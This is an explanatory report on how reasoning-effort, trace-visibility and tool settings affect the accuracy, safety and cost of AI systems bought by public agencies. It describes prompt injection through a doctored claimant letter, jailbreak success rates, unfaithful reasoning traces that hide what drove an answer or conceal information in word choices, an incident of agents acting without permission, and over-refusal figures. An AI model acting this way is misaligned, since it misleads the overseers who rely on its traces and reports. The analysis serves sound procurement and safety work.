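# Reasoning-Model Settings in Procurement and Security Standards

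## Reasoning models, their settings and who controls them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce intermediate reasoning before its answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell such models, directly and through cloud companies, and businesses and public agencies use them for programming, research and work with documents. The supplier or buyer can set how long a model reasons, whether its reasoning is shown, and whether it connects to databases and email. Each choice can change the system's accuracy, safety, security and cost, but a purchase order that names only the model does not specify any of them. A configuration is the model version together with the settings, instructions, tools and safeguards it runs with. Rules for buying or securing AI can apply to the model, to the configuration or to neither.

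Suppose a public benefits agency buys an assistant for its case files. The seller is an integrator, a firm that builds another company's model into a product or service. A caseworker opens a file and asks the assistant whether a household still qualifies now that one member has taken a part-time job.

### Between the question and the answer

An ordinary language model begins its answer at once and writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes other text before its answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, the company's Claude models restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. For the caseworker's question, the model might list the household's members, find the income limit for a household of that size, notice that the payslip covers two weeks rather than a month,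 and redo the calculation. If it has tools, it can pause to request a record, then reason about the result before requesting another.

Customers pay for a model's reasoning even when they cannot see it. OpenAI says a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which it bills as output. If a response reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer pays but gets no visible answer. OpenAI advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together.

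### The settings

Reasoning effort is the setting or token budget that controls how much a model reasons before answering. The names and ranges differ by company, according to the developer guides from OpenAI, Google (for its Gemini 3 series) and Anthropic (*Effort*).

| Developer | Effort values | Default if the request gives none | Reasoning text returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max; not every model accepts all of them | medium on GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | a summary, on request |
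| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high on most models; medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | a summary; on newer models, only on request |
| Google | minimal, low, medium, high; not every model accepts all of them | high on Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium on 3.5 to 3.8 Flash, minimal on Flash-Lite | a summary, on request |

These levels only loosely control how much a model reasons. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* likewise treats levels as relative allowances. The only hard limit in Anthropic's system is a separate cap on total output. At lower effort, Anthropic's models also make fewer and terser tool calls, so the assistant may open fewer documents. OpenAI adds a separate switch between standard and "pro" modes, with pro mode putting more model work into each answer at any given effort.

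The reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model produces while working out its answer. The three companies' APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software sends requests to the models, can return a shortened or rewritten summary of the trace, but not the raw trace. Anthropic has a different model write this summary, and its display setting takes three values: "summarized", "omitted", and a test version called "updates", which returns only the short progress notes that some models write between tool calls. If a customer tries to get around the setting by asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, the request may be refused. The customer's software also receives an encrypted copy of the trace, which it must send back with later requests so that the model can continue from where it stopped. OpenAI and Google use similar encrypted copies.

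An action log records what the system did, such as searches, tool calls and approvals. If a summary describes a check of the household's wages, only the log can establish that the assistant queried the wage database.

Tool access is the set of outside functions and data a model may use, with the permissions attached to each. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes controls over who may use an application connected to ChatGPT, which read and write actions are on, and when ChatGPT must ask a person first. The approval setting ranges from asking every time to never asking, an option only some applications have. Administrators also choose in advance whether to allow all new actions an application gains, allow only those that read data, or block them all. For some applications, administrators cannot control individual actions and can only allow or block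 the whole application.

Tools matter for security because of prompt injection, in which text in a document, web page or message leads a model to follow an outsider's instructions. A claimant could upload a letter with a line in white type telling the assistant to mark the income as verified. If the assistant can only read, the worst result is a wrong answer on the caseworker's screen. If it can write to the case record, the false entry may be there before anyone looks. OpenAI says its safeguards reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

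### One request through the chain

Before a caseworker types anything, the developer has decided which effort levels exist, which one applies by default, whether a customer can turn reasoning off, and what form of the trace leaves its servers. Defaults change between versions. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so Anthropic warns that an integrator that switches to the newer model without sending an effort value gets one level less. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page on OpenAI's models, documents a larger change. Models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium, while GPT-5.1 defaulted to none and did no reasoning unless asked. The meaning of a level can also change between models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5, so "high" produces a different amount of reasoning than it does on Sonnet 5.

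The agency's integrator may reach the model through a cloud host. Anthropic lists Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud among the places where the effort setting works, and Google Cloud has two versions of the service, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. The host's documents can differ from the developer's. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a page in the European Sovereign Cloud edition of Amazon's documentation, marks high as the default for a group of Claude models that includes Opus 5.5 and says that Claude "always thinks" at that level. Anthropic gives medium as the default for Opus 5.5 and does not guarantee reasoning at any level. Amazon's page may be simplified, or the host may behave differently; a buyer cannot tell from the documents. An integrator can at least remove the doubt about the default by sending an explicit effort value with every request. Hosts also affect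 how much of the reasoning is visible. According to Google's *Thinking*, trace summaries appear by default in the company's cloud console, but software calling the same models gets them only on request.

Sometimes a service between the integrator and the model changes the setting. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that forwards requests to many developers' models. For Gemini 3 models, its common translation turns "low" into low and every other effort level into high, according to Vercel, so an integrator that asks for medium gets high unless it uses Google's own parameter. A router also picks the model. Microsoft's router is a language model that selects a model based on each prompt's complexity, task type and other attributes. The customer can set it to favour quality, cost or a balance of the two, and can restrict which models it uses. In a recent version, the available models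 include some from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If the router selects a reasoning model, it passes along the caller's effort value. Two caseworkers with similar questions could then get answers from different companies' models at nominally equal effort.

The integrator has the most control. It sets the effort value in each request, chooses the tools, decides whether to request trace summaries and whether to show them, and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Those instructions can change how much the model reasons even when the effort setting stays the same. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* offers sample wording, including a line telling the model to respond directly when in doubt. The agency would not see that line in a list of settings.

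Records of a model's reasoning settings can be wrong. OpenAI lets an integrator raise or lower effort partway through a conversation, but the effort field in later responses still shows the original value. If the integrator raises effort from low to high, an auditor who reads only that field would record "low" for an answer produced at high. If software switches reasoning on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's API disables reasoning for that request without returning an error. The integrator can detect this by checking whether the response contains any reasoning blocks, but the agency can detect it only if the integrator's product passes that information on.

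What the agency's own administrator can change depends on the product. In the large developers' office products the controls are fairly rich:

- In ChatGPT Enterprise, administrators decide which roles may use which models and can look up the access that any one member has, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. They also set the starting model, reasoning level and speed for Work and Codex, the product's agents for office tasks and code.
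- In Claude's Enterprise plan, owners can cap the effort members may select, for everyone or by role (Anthropic's *Manage model access for your organization*), and can choose the model and effort on which new conversations start (Anthropic's *Set a default model for your organization*).

These controls have gaps. A member who builds a "workspace agent" in ChatGPT sets that agent's tool permissions, and the approval settings for ordinary conversations do not apply to it. The builder can also choose the agent's reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*, which cover the plan for smaller businesses. The model behind a setting can also change without anyone touching the setting. When OpenAI added GPT-6 to the ChatGPT menu, it moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model at the same effort, but did not move those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name.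 A case-file assistant from an integrator may give the agency's administrator all of these controls or none, depending on what the integrator built and what the contract required.

End users often have a menu for choosing reasoning settings. ChatGPT Enterprise members can choose among Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, within what the administrator allows. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* describes a Claude menu that covers all three. A caseworker without such a menu can still influence reasoning through the wording of a message. According to Anthropic, adding "Please think hard before responding" encourages Claude to reason on that turn, and asking for a direct answer discourages it on most models.

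Once these people have chosen their settings, the model determines how much reasoning each request gets. The amount varies with the request's apparent difficulty, and a simple question may get none. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking and Google calls it dynamic thinking. Anthropic reports that requests which only process tool results can skip reasoning even at the two highest levels, and that reasoning per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows. This could matter a good deal to the agency, because the decisive step in an eligibility question often comes late, after the assistant has fetched several records. A vendor's demonstration on short, fresh questions would not test that step. All three developers report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, so an integrator can check how much reasoning a given answer received.

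ChatGPT also used to raise the reasoning level automatically on some messages sent in Instant mode. OpenAI has ended this in Enterprise workspaces, except those set up for specialised medical routing. Older models may still reroute requests that touch on safety or personal finance. An earlier version of the same help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, written while GPT-6 Astra was rolling out, described administrator controls over automatic routing.

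### How many configurations one name can cover

The agency's assistant has four effort levels, from low to xhigh. It can show caseworkers no reasoning text, short progress notes or a summary. It comes with five tools, each of which can be on or off: searching the case file, looking up the policy manual, querying wage records, writing a note to the case record and sending a letter to the claimant. The number of configurations is

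4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 384,

all under one model name.

The figure of 384 overstates the variety in one respect. The display setting changes what people see but not the model's reasoning, so the assistant can behave in 4 × 32 = 128 ways, each with three display options. In other respects, 384 is far too low. If each tool can be off, on with a person's approval, or on without it, the total becomes 4 × 3 × 3⁵ = 2,916, not counting changes to the system prompt, the host or a router.

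No agency will test thousands of combinations, most of which would be unsuitable for benefits work, but a test result applies only to the configuration that produced it. The research organisation TAIRC makes this point in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, noting that resellers, integrators and the agency itself each add layers, so the model named in a proposal may not be the system employees use. It recommends a configuration record, a dated document that links the vendor's general claims to the service under evaluation.

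### Kinds of rule

Whether anyone must keep such a record depends on the kind of rule involved and whether it has been finalised, because drafts are not binding. A law binds everyone within its scope, whether they agreed to it or not. A technical standard is a published specification that becomes compulsory only when a law or contract requires it. Voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends practices and carries no penalty. A certification is an assessor's finding that a product or organisation met a stated standard, within a stated scope, at the time of the assessment. A contract clause binds the parties who signed and gives the buyer a remedy against the seller.

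Some documents do not fit a single type. Memoranda from the White House budget office instruct federal agencies on how to buy and use AI, and they affect a vendor through the terms an agency writes into its contract. As TAIRC notes, they do not automatically govern state or local bodies, so a state benefits agency might buy the same assistant as a federal one under quite different duties. A security authorization, an official's permission to run a system after a security review, does not show whether the assistant determines eligibility correctly.

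## Reasoning length: effects on accuracy, safety and cost

The benefits agency could specify an effort level in its contract, on the theory that models make fewer mistakes when they reason longer. Experiments from 2026 support that theory for some models and tasks and contradict it for others. In one experiment, a model's rate of safe responses to disguised harmful requests in long documents rose from 12% to 63% as effort increased from low to high. In another, raising effort above the default increased collisions by half and barely changed the share of tasks completed.

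### How extra reasoning can help or hurt

Extra reasoning gives a model room to check its work, as the assistant did with the payslip. It can also help with safety. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a model has to recognise such a request before it can refuse, and sometimes the harm only becomes clear when several facts are considered together.

Longer reasoning can also cause problems. A model may carry an early mistake or an irrelevant detail through its reasoning, rationalise an answer it already leaned towards, or be swayed by hostile text. Reasoning also takes time, which matters when events continue while the model works.

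Studies from 2025 found both benefits and harms from longer reasoning. *RAPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about risk, cites earlier studies in which more reasoning tokens made models harder to attack. Other researchers described "inverse scaling", in which accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, for example on counting questions padded with irrelevant details. The models in the 2025 studies are now old, so the 2026 results are a better guide.

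### Accuracy

More reasoning usually helps with hard problems in mathematics and coding, but the highest setting is not always best. On Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort, which is below the top setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model first named max as the best level, and the company corrected it two days after publication.

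The choice of model can matter more than the setting. Digital Applied (2026) reports results from the same card on FrontierCode, a test of realistic programming tasks. On its harder subset at xhigh effort, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. According to the card, Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model at any effort. A buyer who required xhigh effort but let the integrator choose the model could therefore get worse code than one who required medium effort on a stronger model. These results come from a developer's comparison of its own product with others, and programming differs from benefits casework.

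### Harm that a model has to piece together

The strongest evidence for higher effort comes from Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026). In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, they used a language model to split each of 100 harmful requests from a public test set into two, three or four incomplete fragments. They presented the fragments alone or scattered through up to 64,000 tokens of text from books, then asked a neutral question. To answer it, the tested model had to infer the harmful aim.

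A separate model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it served that aim. The safety ratio is the share of answers that scored below 5. When the request appeared in one piece, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120b had safety ratios of 98 to 100%. When the model had to assemble the request from parts, reasoning effort greatly affected the safety ratio.

| Text added around the fragments | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
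|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

With no added text, nearly all the gain came between low and medium effort. In the long documents, each increase in effort helped, but even at high effort more than a third of the answers fully served the harmful aim. Fu and colleagues also report overall figures of 27.0%, 64.6% and 80.4% across all lengths. The first is too low to be a plain average of the three lengths tested, because two of the results, 72% and 12%, would put that average at 28% even if the third were zero. The results for each length are therefore safer to rely on.

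The reasoning traces of a smaller model, GPT-oss-20b, suggest why effort helped. With documents of 16,000 tokens, its average trace grew from 311 characters (roughly 50 words) at low effort to 1,949 at medium and 3,884 at high. The share of safe responses rose from 7% to 60% and then 76%. The most common failure at low effort was combining the fragments without recognising the result as harmful, which fell from 72.7% of responses at low effort to 13.0% at high. Responses in which the model gave a warning but complied anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%.

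Extra reasoning seems to help a model detect a problem that nobody has pointed out. Fu and colleagues call their trace analysis observational, and they used reasoning effort to diagnose the failure, not as a defence against it. Still, a case file is also a long set of documents in which the important fact may be spread across several pages, so this finding would be the best argument for an agency that wanted a minimum effort level.

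### How early a model decides to refuse

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) asked whether reasoning changes the decision to refuse or only follows it. They ran four open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which look suspicious. They recorded each model's internal state at the first token of reasoning, before it had written anything informative, and trained a simple classifier to predict from that state whether the model would refuse in its final answer. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, was 0.84 to 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5.

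They then cut traces off partway and had the model answer from that point, eight times for each cut. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, the quantity

4*q*(1 − *q*)

equals 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After the first 20% of the trace its average was already below 0.2. A split of seven to one would give 0.44, so more than half of the cuts must have produced eight matching decisions. Some traces did swing between refusing and complying later on, but 71 to 92% of those swings had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

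This looks a lot like rationalisation, at least for refusals, but the pattern may not hold for casework. Ri and colleagues cite other research in which a model's internal state revealed the answers to easy reasoning problems early on, but much less so for hard ones. The assistant's answer to a difficult eligibility question may still depend on what it works out midway through its trace.

Cutting the reasoning short is a weak defence if the model decides early whether to comply. Ri and colleagues tested this by stopping each trace at a fraction of its natural length and forcing an answer. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, longer reasoning tended to increase compliance with both harmful and harmless requests, so a shorter limit would somewhat reduce harmful answers but increase needless refusals. In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, less reasoning led to more harmful answers. Turning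 reasoning on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of requests, and forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point also changed little.

The content of a model's first reasoning steps may matter more for safety than the length of its reasoning. *RAPO* reports that reasoning traces ending in refusal spent a larger share of their tokens on safety than traces in which an attack succeeded, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that inserts "Wait, think safely" when a model's reasoning starts to look unsafe. On one test, the monitor cut the success rate of attacks on the model LlamaV-o1 from 63.33% to 5.74%, and inserting the phrase within the first one to three steps was usually enough. Phrases such as "Wait, think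 again", which ask for more reasoning without mentioning safety, failed.

Reminders of this kind can make a model refuse more harmless requests. The monitor's designers checked mathematics scores, which barely changed, but those scores don't measure refusals. When Ri and colleagues tried a similar method on Olmo-3-7B-Think, compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 32.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 44.9%, an increase that a benefits office would quickly notice.

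### Thinking mode on and off

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models with thinking switched on and off, using 520 harmful instructions both as written and rephrased with six known attack methods. The table gives the share of responses that a separate judge model classed as safe.

| Model | No attack, thinking off | No attack, thinking on | Under attack, thinking off | Under attack, thinking on |
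|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8% | 75.0% | 84.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 97.3% | 75.6% | 52.0% |

Both models did worse with thinking on, and much worse under attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that each reasoning step gives hostile text another chance to influence the model, but they did not test this directly. Pangu refused 86.2% of the requests behind its 75.0% figure, so the judge must have classed at least 11% of its responses as both refusals and unsafe. The judge may have counted harmful material in the reasoning against the answer, which would mean that part of the drop comes from how it assessed the output.

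Adding a safety instruction to Qwen3-8B's system prompt improved its score under attack more than turning thinking off did. With thinking on, telling the model that it was a safe and harmless assistant raised its score from 52.0% to 90.8%. With thinking off and no such instruction, it scored 75.6%. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions on its claude.ai service improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

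Results for larger models come mainly from prompt injection tests and show a smaller effect from thinking mode. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* draws on Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8. With thinking on and no added safeguards, attacks through web pages succeeded on 31.5% of attempts. Safeguards cut that to 0.5%. VentureBeat reports a rate of zero with thinking off, apparently with the safeguards still running. If so, turning thinking off lowered the rate by half a percentage point, compared with 31 points for the safeguards.

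In tests where the model operates a computer, the effect of extended thinking on prompt injection varies by model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of another Anthropic card, lists single-attempt attack success rates of 12.0% with extended thinking and 14.4% without it for Sonnet 4.6, and 0.43% and 0.39% for Mythos Preview. The task and the model's generation made far larger differences. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on. For the newer Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios.

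An agency worried about a doctored letter in a claimant's file would do better to specify the model version and safeguards than the effort level.

### Harm from delay

*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and a Claude Fable model, in a simulation that kept running while they reasoned. Each model steered a robot along city pavements among pedestrians and vehicles. At each step, the model received camera images and chose to move, turn or wait. A pedestrian could walk into the robot before the model had decided.

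They ran 36 routes in the busiest conditions at three effort levels for each model. Going from the vendor's default to the higher setting changed these averages:

| Average across eight models | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its destination | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Collisions per run while moving | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Collisions per run while reasoning | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| All collisions per run | 40.7 | 62.0 |

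All eight models had a worse overall safety score at higher reasoning effort than at medium. Their decisions were slightly better at higher effort, and the robot hit fewer things while carrying them out, but it stood in the way for longer. Fable's response time rose from 5.8 seconds at medium effort to 51.9 seconds at the higher setting, while its progress per decision rose from 1.69 to 1.88 metres.

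A caseworker reviewing a file can probably wait a minute for a careful answer. But the same agency might use the same model to answer telephone calls or block a suspicious login. In those uses, a required minimum amount of reasoning could make the service less safe, and a test that pauses the clock during reasoning would not detect this. When Xu and colleagues paused the clock in their test, the same models at default effort averaged 3.3 collisions per run.

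### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the conflict comes from real differences between models. GPT-oss-20b gave fewer harmful answers with more reasoning in both of the studies that included it, while the three other models that Ri and colleagues studied gave more. Ri and colleagues also found that GPT-oss-20b refused more harmless requests with more reasoning, which slightly weakens the case for higher effort. Fu and colleagues did not report needless refusals by effort level, so some of the rise from 7% to 76% may reflect general caution.

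The effects of reasoning training are easy to confuse with those of reasoning length. Ghosal and colleagues report that attacks using images succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL, an ordinary model, and 69.07% of the time against R1-Onevision, a version that other developers had trained further to reason. The gap shows that reasoning training can weaken earlier safety training. Because the comparison is between two models, it gives no reason to expect that lowering the effort setting would restore safety.

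The tasks also differ. Fu and colleagues hid the harm, so extra reasoning could help a model find it. Wang and colleagues used instructions whose aim was openly stated, except where the attacks disguised it, so a model may gain little from more reasoning steps.

Fu and colleagues counted every answer short of full compliance as safe, including muddled and incomplete ones. This can be misleading. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that compression, which shrinks a model's memory use, often made models appear harder to attack, but many of the "safe" responses were failed attempts to comply. Under one kind of compression, refusals fell while failed attempts rose sharply. An effort setting that makes a model less capable could get a good safety score in the same way, so a buyer should ask for separate figures for refusals and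 failed attempts.

### What longer reasoning costs

The cost of reasoning for a day is

cases × reasoning tokens per case × price per million tokens ÷ 1,000,000.

Suppose the agency handles 1,000 cases a day at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. At 2,000 reasoning tokens per case, it uses 2 million tokens and pays $20 a day, while at 12,000 it uses 12 million and pays $120. Over 250 working days, the two settings cost $5,000 and $30,000. These figures exclude the cost of the visible answers and the documents the model reads.

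Real prices can be higher. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, recorded a price of $25 per million output tokens for that model in November 2025. At that price, the $20 and $120 would become $50 and $300. The cost also depends on the model version. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matches or exceeds Fable 5 on agentic coding tests at roughly half the cost per task, so upgrading could save as much as lowering the effort setting.

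For casework, the difference in cost is small compared with the cost of an error. The longer setting in the example adds $100 a day, or 10 cents a case. If correcting a wrong decision costs the agency $50 in staff time, the extra reasoning pays for itself by preventing two more errors in every 1,000 cases. The agency can check whether it prevents that many by running the same past cases at both settings. The result would be different for a service that answers millions of simple questions.

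### Could a standard require an effort level?

Some evidence supports requiring a minimum reasoning effort. At the lowest setting, models missed harm that they caught when they reasoned for longer, and the first step up from low often brought most of the benefit. A minimum would also stop an integrator from quietly lowering effort to save money after winning the contract. Finally, it would give reviewers more reasoning to examine. They can learn little from 50 words, although a longer trace is not necessarily a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

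Reasoning levels are hard to specify in a standard because effort labels are not comparable across vendors or model versions. Xu and colleagues therefore had to choose levels separately for each of their eight models. A minimum number of tokens would avoid this problem, but it would conflict with adaptive thinking and force models to reason at length on simple lookups. For several of the models tested, it would also increase harmful compliance or dangerous delay, which would work against the purpose of a safety standard.

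A maximum reasoning length makes sense for controlling costs and response times. It has little support as a safety measure, because most decisions to refuse or comply are settled before a practical limit would take effect.

On this evidence, a standard should not set one minimum or maximum reasoning effort for all models. It could require the buyer and vendor to agree on a range for a named configuration and task, and to support that range with tests of accuracy, compliance with harmful requests, needless refusal and response time at each end. If the vendor changed the model or redefined its effort levels, the range would lapse until someone repeated the tests. For the benefits assistant, the agreement might require medium effort or higher for eligibility questions that draw on several documents, and allow low effort for finding a page in the policy manual.

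## Reasoning traces: who may see them and what they prove

If the benefits agency stops a household's payments on the assistant's advice and the household appeals, the agency might want a contract that guarantees access to the assistant's reasoning trace so that it can explain the advice. Large developers would usually provide only a summary. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that traces are better for spotting errors and misconduct than for establishing why a model gave a particular answer.

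### What the buyer receives

A vendor can supply the full trace, a summary, an encrypted copy or nothing.

| What the vendor supplies | Who can read the reasoning | Who stores it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The integrator, and anyone it shares the trace with | Whoever runs the model and whoever receives the trace | As long as their own rules allow |
| Trace summary | The same people can read the summary, but not the original | The integrator keeps the summary; the developer may keep a copy | The integrator decides for its copy; OpenAI's default for stored responses is at least 30 days |
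| Encrypted trace | Only the developer's systems | The integrator | Until the integrator deletes it |
| No trace, because the model did no reasoning | Nobody | Nobody | Not applicable |

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers gets the full trace and controls who reads it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full reasoning, but Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. The blogger McCanna writes in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that customers can get the full text under an enterprise agreement. A buyer who needs the full text should get Anthropic's answer in writing before signing.

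Reasoning summaries are sometimes missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found up to 80% of summaries missing when GPT-6 Astra carried out long simulated cyberattacks. In an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to be OpenAI staff replied that the o3 model sometimes omits summaries, particularly when a request includes tools. The benefits assistant uses tools in almost every request, so the agency should count how many summaries it receives.

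Encrypted traces are of little use in an archive. McCanna found that the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, held a 600-character signature and no reasoning text. According to Anthropic, encrypted traces from several of the newest Claude models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning from a conversation if the customer switches model families, moves to a less capable model or changes organisation. An agency that replaced its integrator could therefore have years of encrypted files that neither it nor the new firm could use.

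If the reasoning field is empty, the count of reasoning tokens shows whether the developer hid the reasoning or the model did none.

The developer's copy may not last until an appeal. By default, OpenAI stores responses from its main API for at least 30 days. It also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety concern requires it. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which turns off both kinds of storage for most uses. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material. It can also withdraw the option for particular models to investigate severe risks, with written notice to the customer. Outside services that the assistant uses as tools have their own retention rules. If a household appeals after 60 days, the agency can count only on its own records.

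### Users, auditors and the developer's monitors

The developer's software may still be able to read a trace that caseworkers cannot see. OpenAI monitors all tool-using requests to GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, using a system modelled on an internal one that reads whole sessions, including traces. Automated checks can also run under zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes safety systems that check each interaction without retaining it, and previews a system that looks for risks across several interactions. If a contract specifies only that traces are "not visible", it is unclear whether the developer's monitors, the developer's staff or the integrator can read them.

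Auditors need separate rules on access to traces. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) recommend that developers give raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Developers in a pilot risk assessment have already shared raw traces from their internal models with METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access where a specific safety question justifies it.

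These arrangements let specialists study whether a model is dangerous. An auditor reviewing one household's case would need the trace from a particular afternoon several months earlier, and neither precedent covers that kind of access.

### Why buyers want traces and developers withhold them

A readable trace can reveal a mistake in time to fix it. If the assistant treats a two-week payslip as a month's income, the final answer may give only a total, while the trace shows the faulty step. Traces also help after something goes wrong. Davies and Bearman cite an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. The case is concrete, although OpenAI was judging its own system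 after the event.

Davies and Bearman say developers withhold traces mainly because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out, and because competitors could train their own models on them. OpenAI says it removes reasoning between accounts and models as a safeguard against this kind of copying. The risk of copying is a good reason not to publish traces, but a weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

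The agency has its own reasons for caution. Its system prompt might list the discrepancies that should trigger a fraud referral, and a trace shown to claimants could repeat that list. Traces can also expose personal data. A fluent trace can also lead a caseworker to trust a wrong answer, especially if the trace omits what led to that answer.

### Does a trace state what drove the answer?

Davies and Bearman describe three ways a trace can mislead. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Or it may hide information in word choices that look ordinary to a reader.

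Researchers test for each problem by changing the question or the trace and observing the effect. To detect after-the-fact justification, they add a hint to the question and, if it changes the answer, check whether the trace mentions it. To find out whether the answer depends on the written steps, they cut or corrupt the trace and see whether the answer changes. To look for hidden information, they reword the trace without changing its meaning and check whether performance drops.

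*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models often gave the same answer after their traces were cut or errors were deliberately added, and in which models acted on biased hints that did not appear in their traces. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, adds that models given a correct answer as a hint often invent a derivation for it. It also describes "silent error corrections", in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps and fixes it internally without changing the text. A reviewer who found such a mistake might wrongly conclude that the answer was also incorrect.

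Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI ran hint-style tests on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In one set of health questions, the hint was a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a benefits file, a former caseworker's note that a claimant "seems evasive" might similarly influence the result while the trace discussed only income and household size.

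Traces are more informative when a model cannot do the task without them. OpenAI gave Astra programming work along with secret mathematics problems that took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of the problems, but a monitor that could read everything always detected this. If a task requires written reasoning, the model apparently has to write it where a reader can find it.

Models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well models solved competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, and rated each problem's difficulty in minutes. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems rated at 30.9 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rate on problems rated at 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Mathematics contests are also a poor proxy for casework.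 Still, many eligibility checks take a trained person less than half an hour, and the model may not need its trace for those.

On the other side, Davies and Bearman cite an evaluation of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, who argue that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. Davies and Bearman also report that Anthropic found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models in internal tests, though some remains. An explanation that helps predict a model's later answers can still be wrong about the answer under appeal.

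### How well traces support monitoring

OpenAI also tested what a monitor gains from reading traces. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions about what Astra had done. It saw only the trace, only the actions and final output, or everything. The scoring method combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears. In essence it is

score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

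A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

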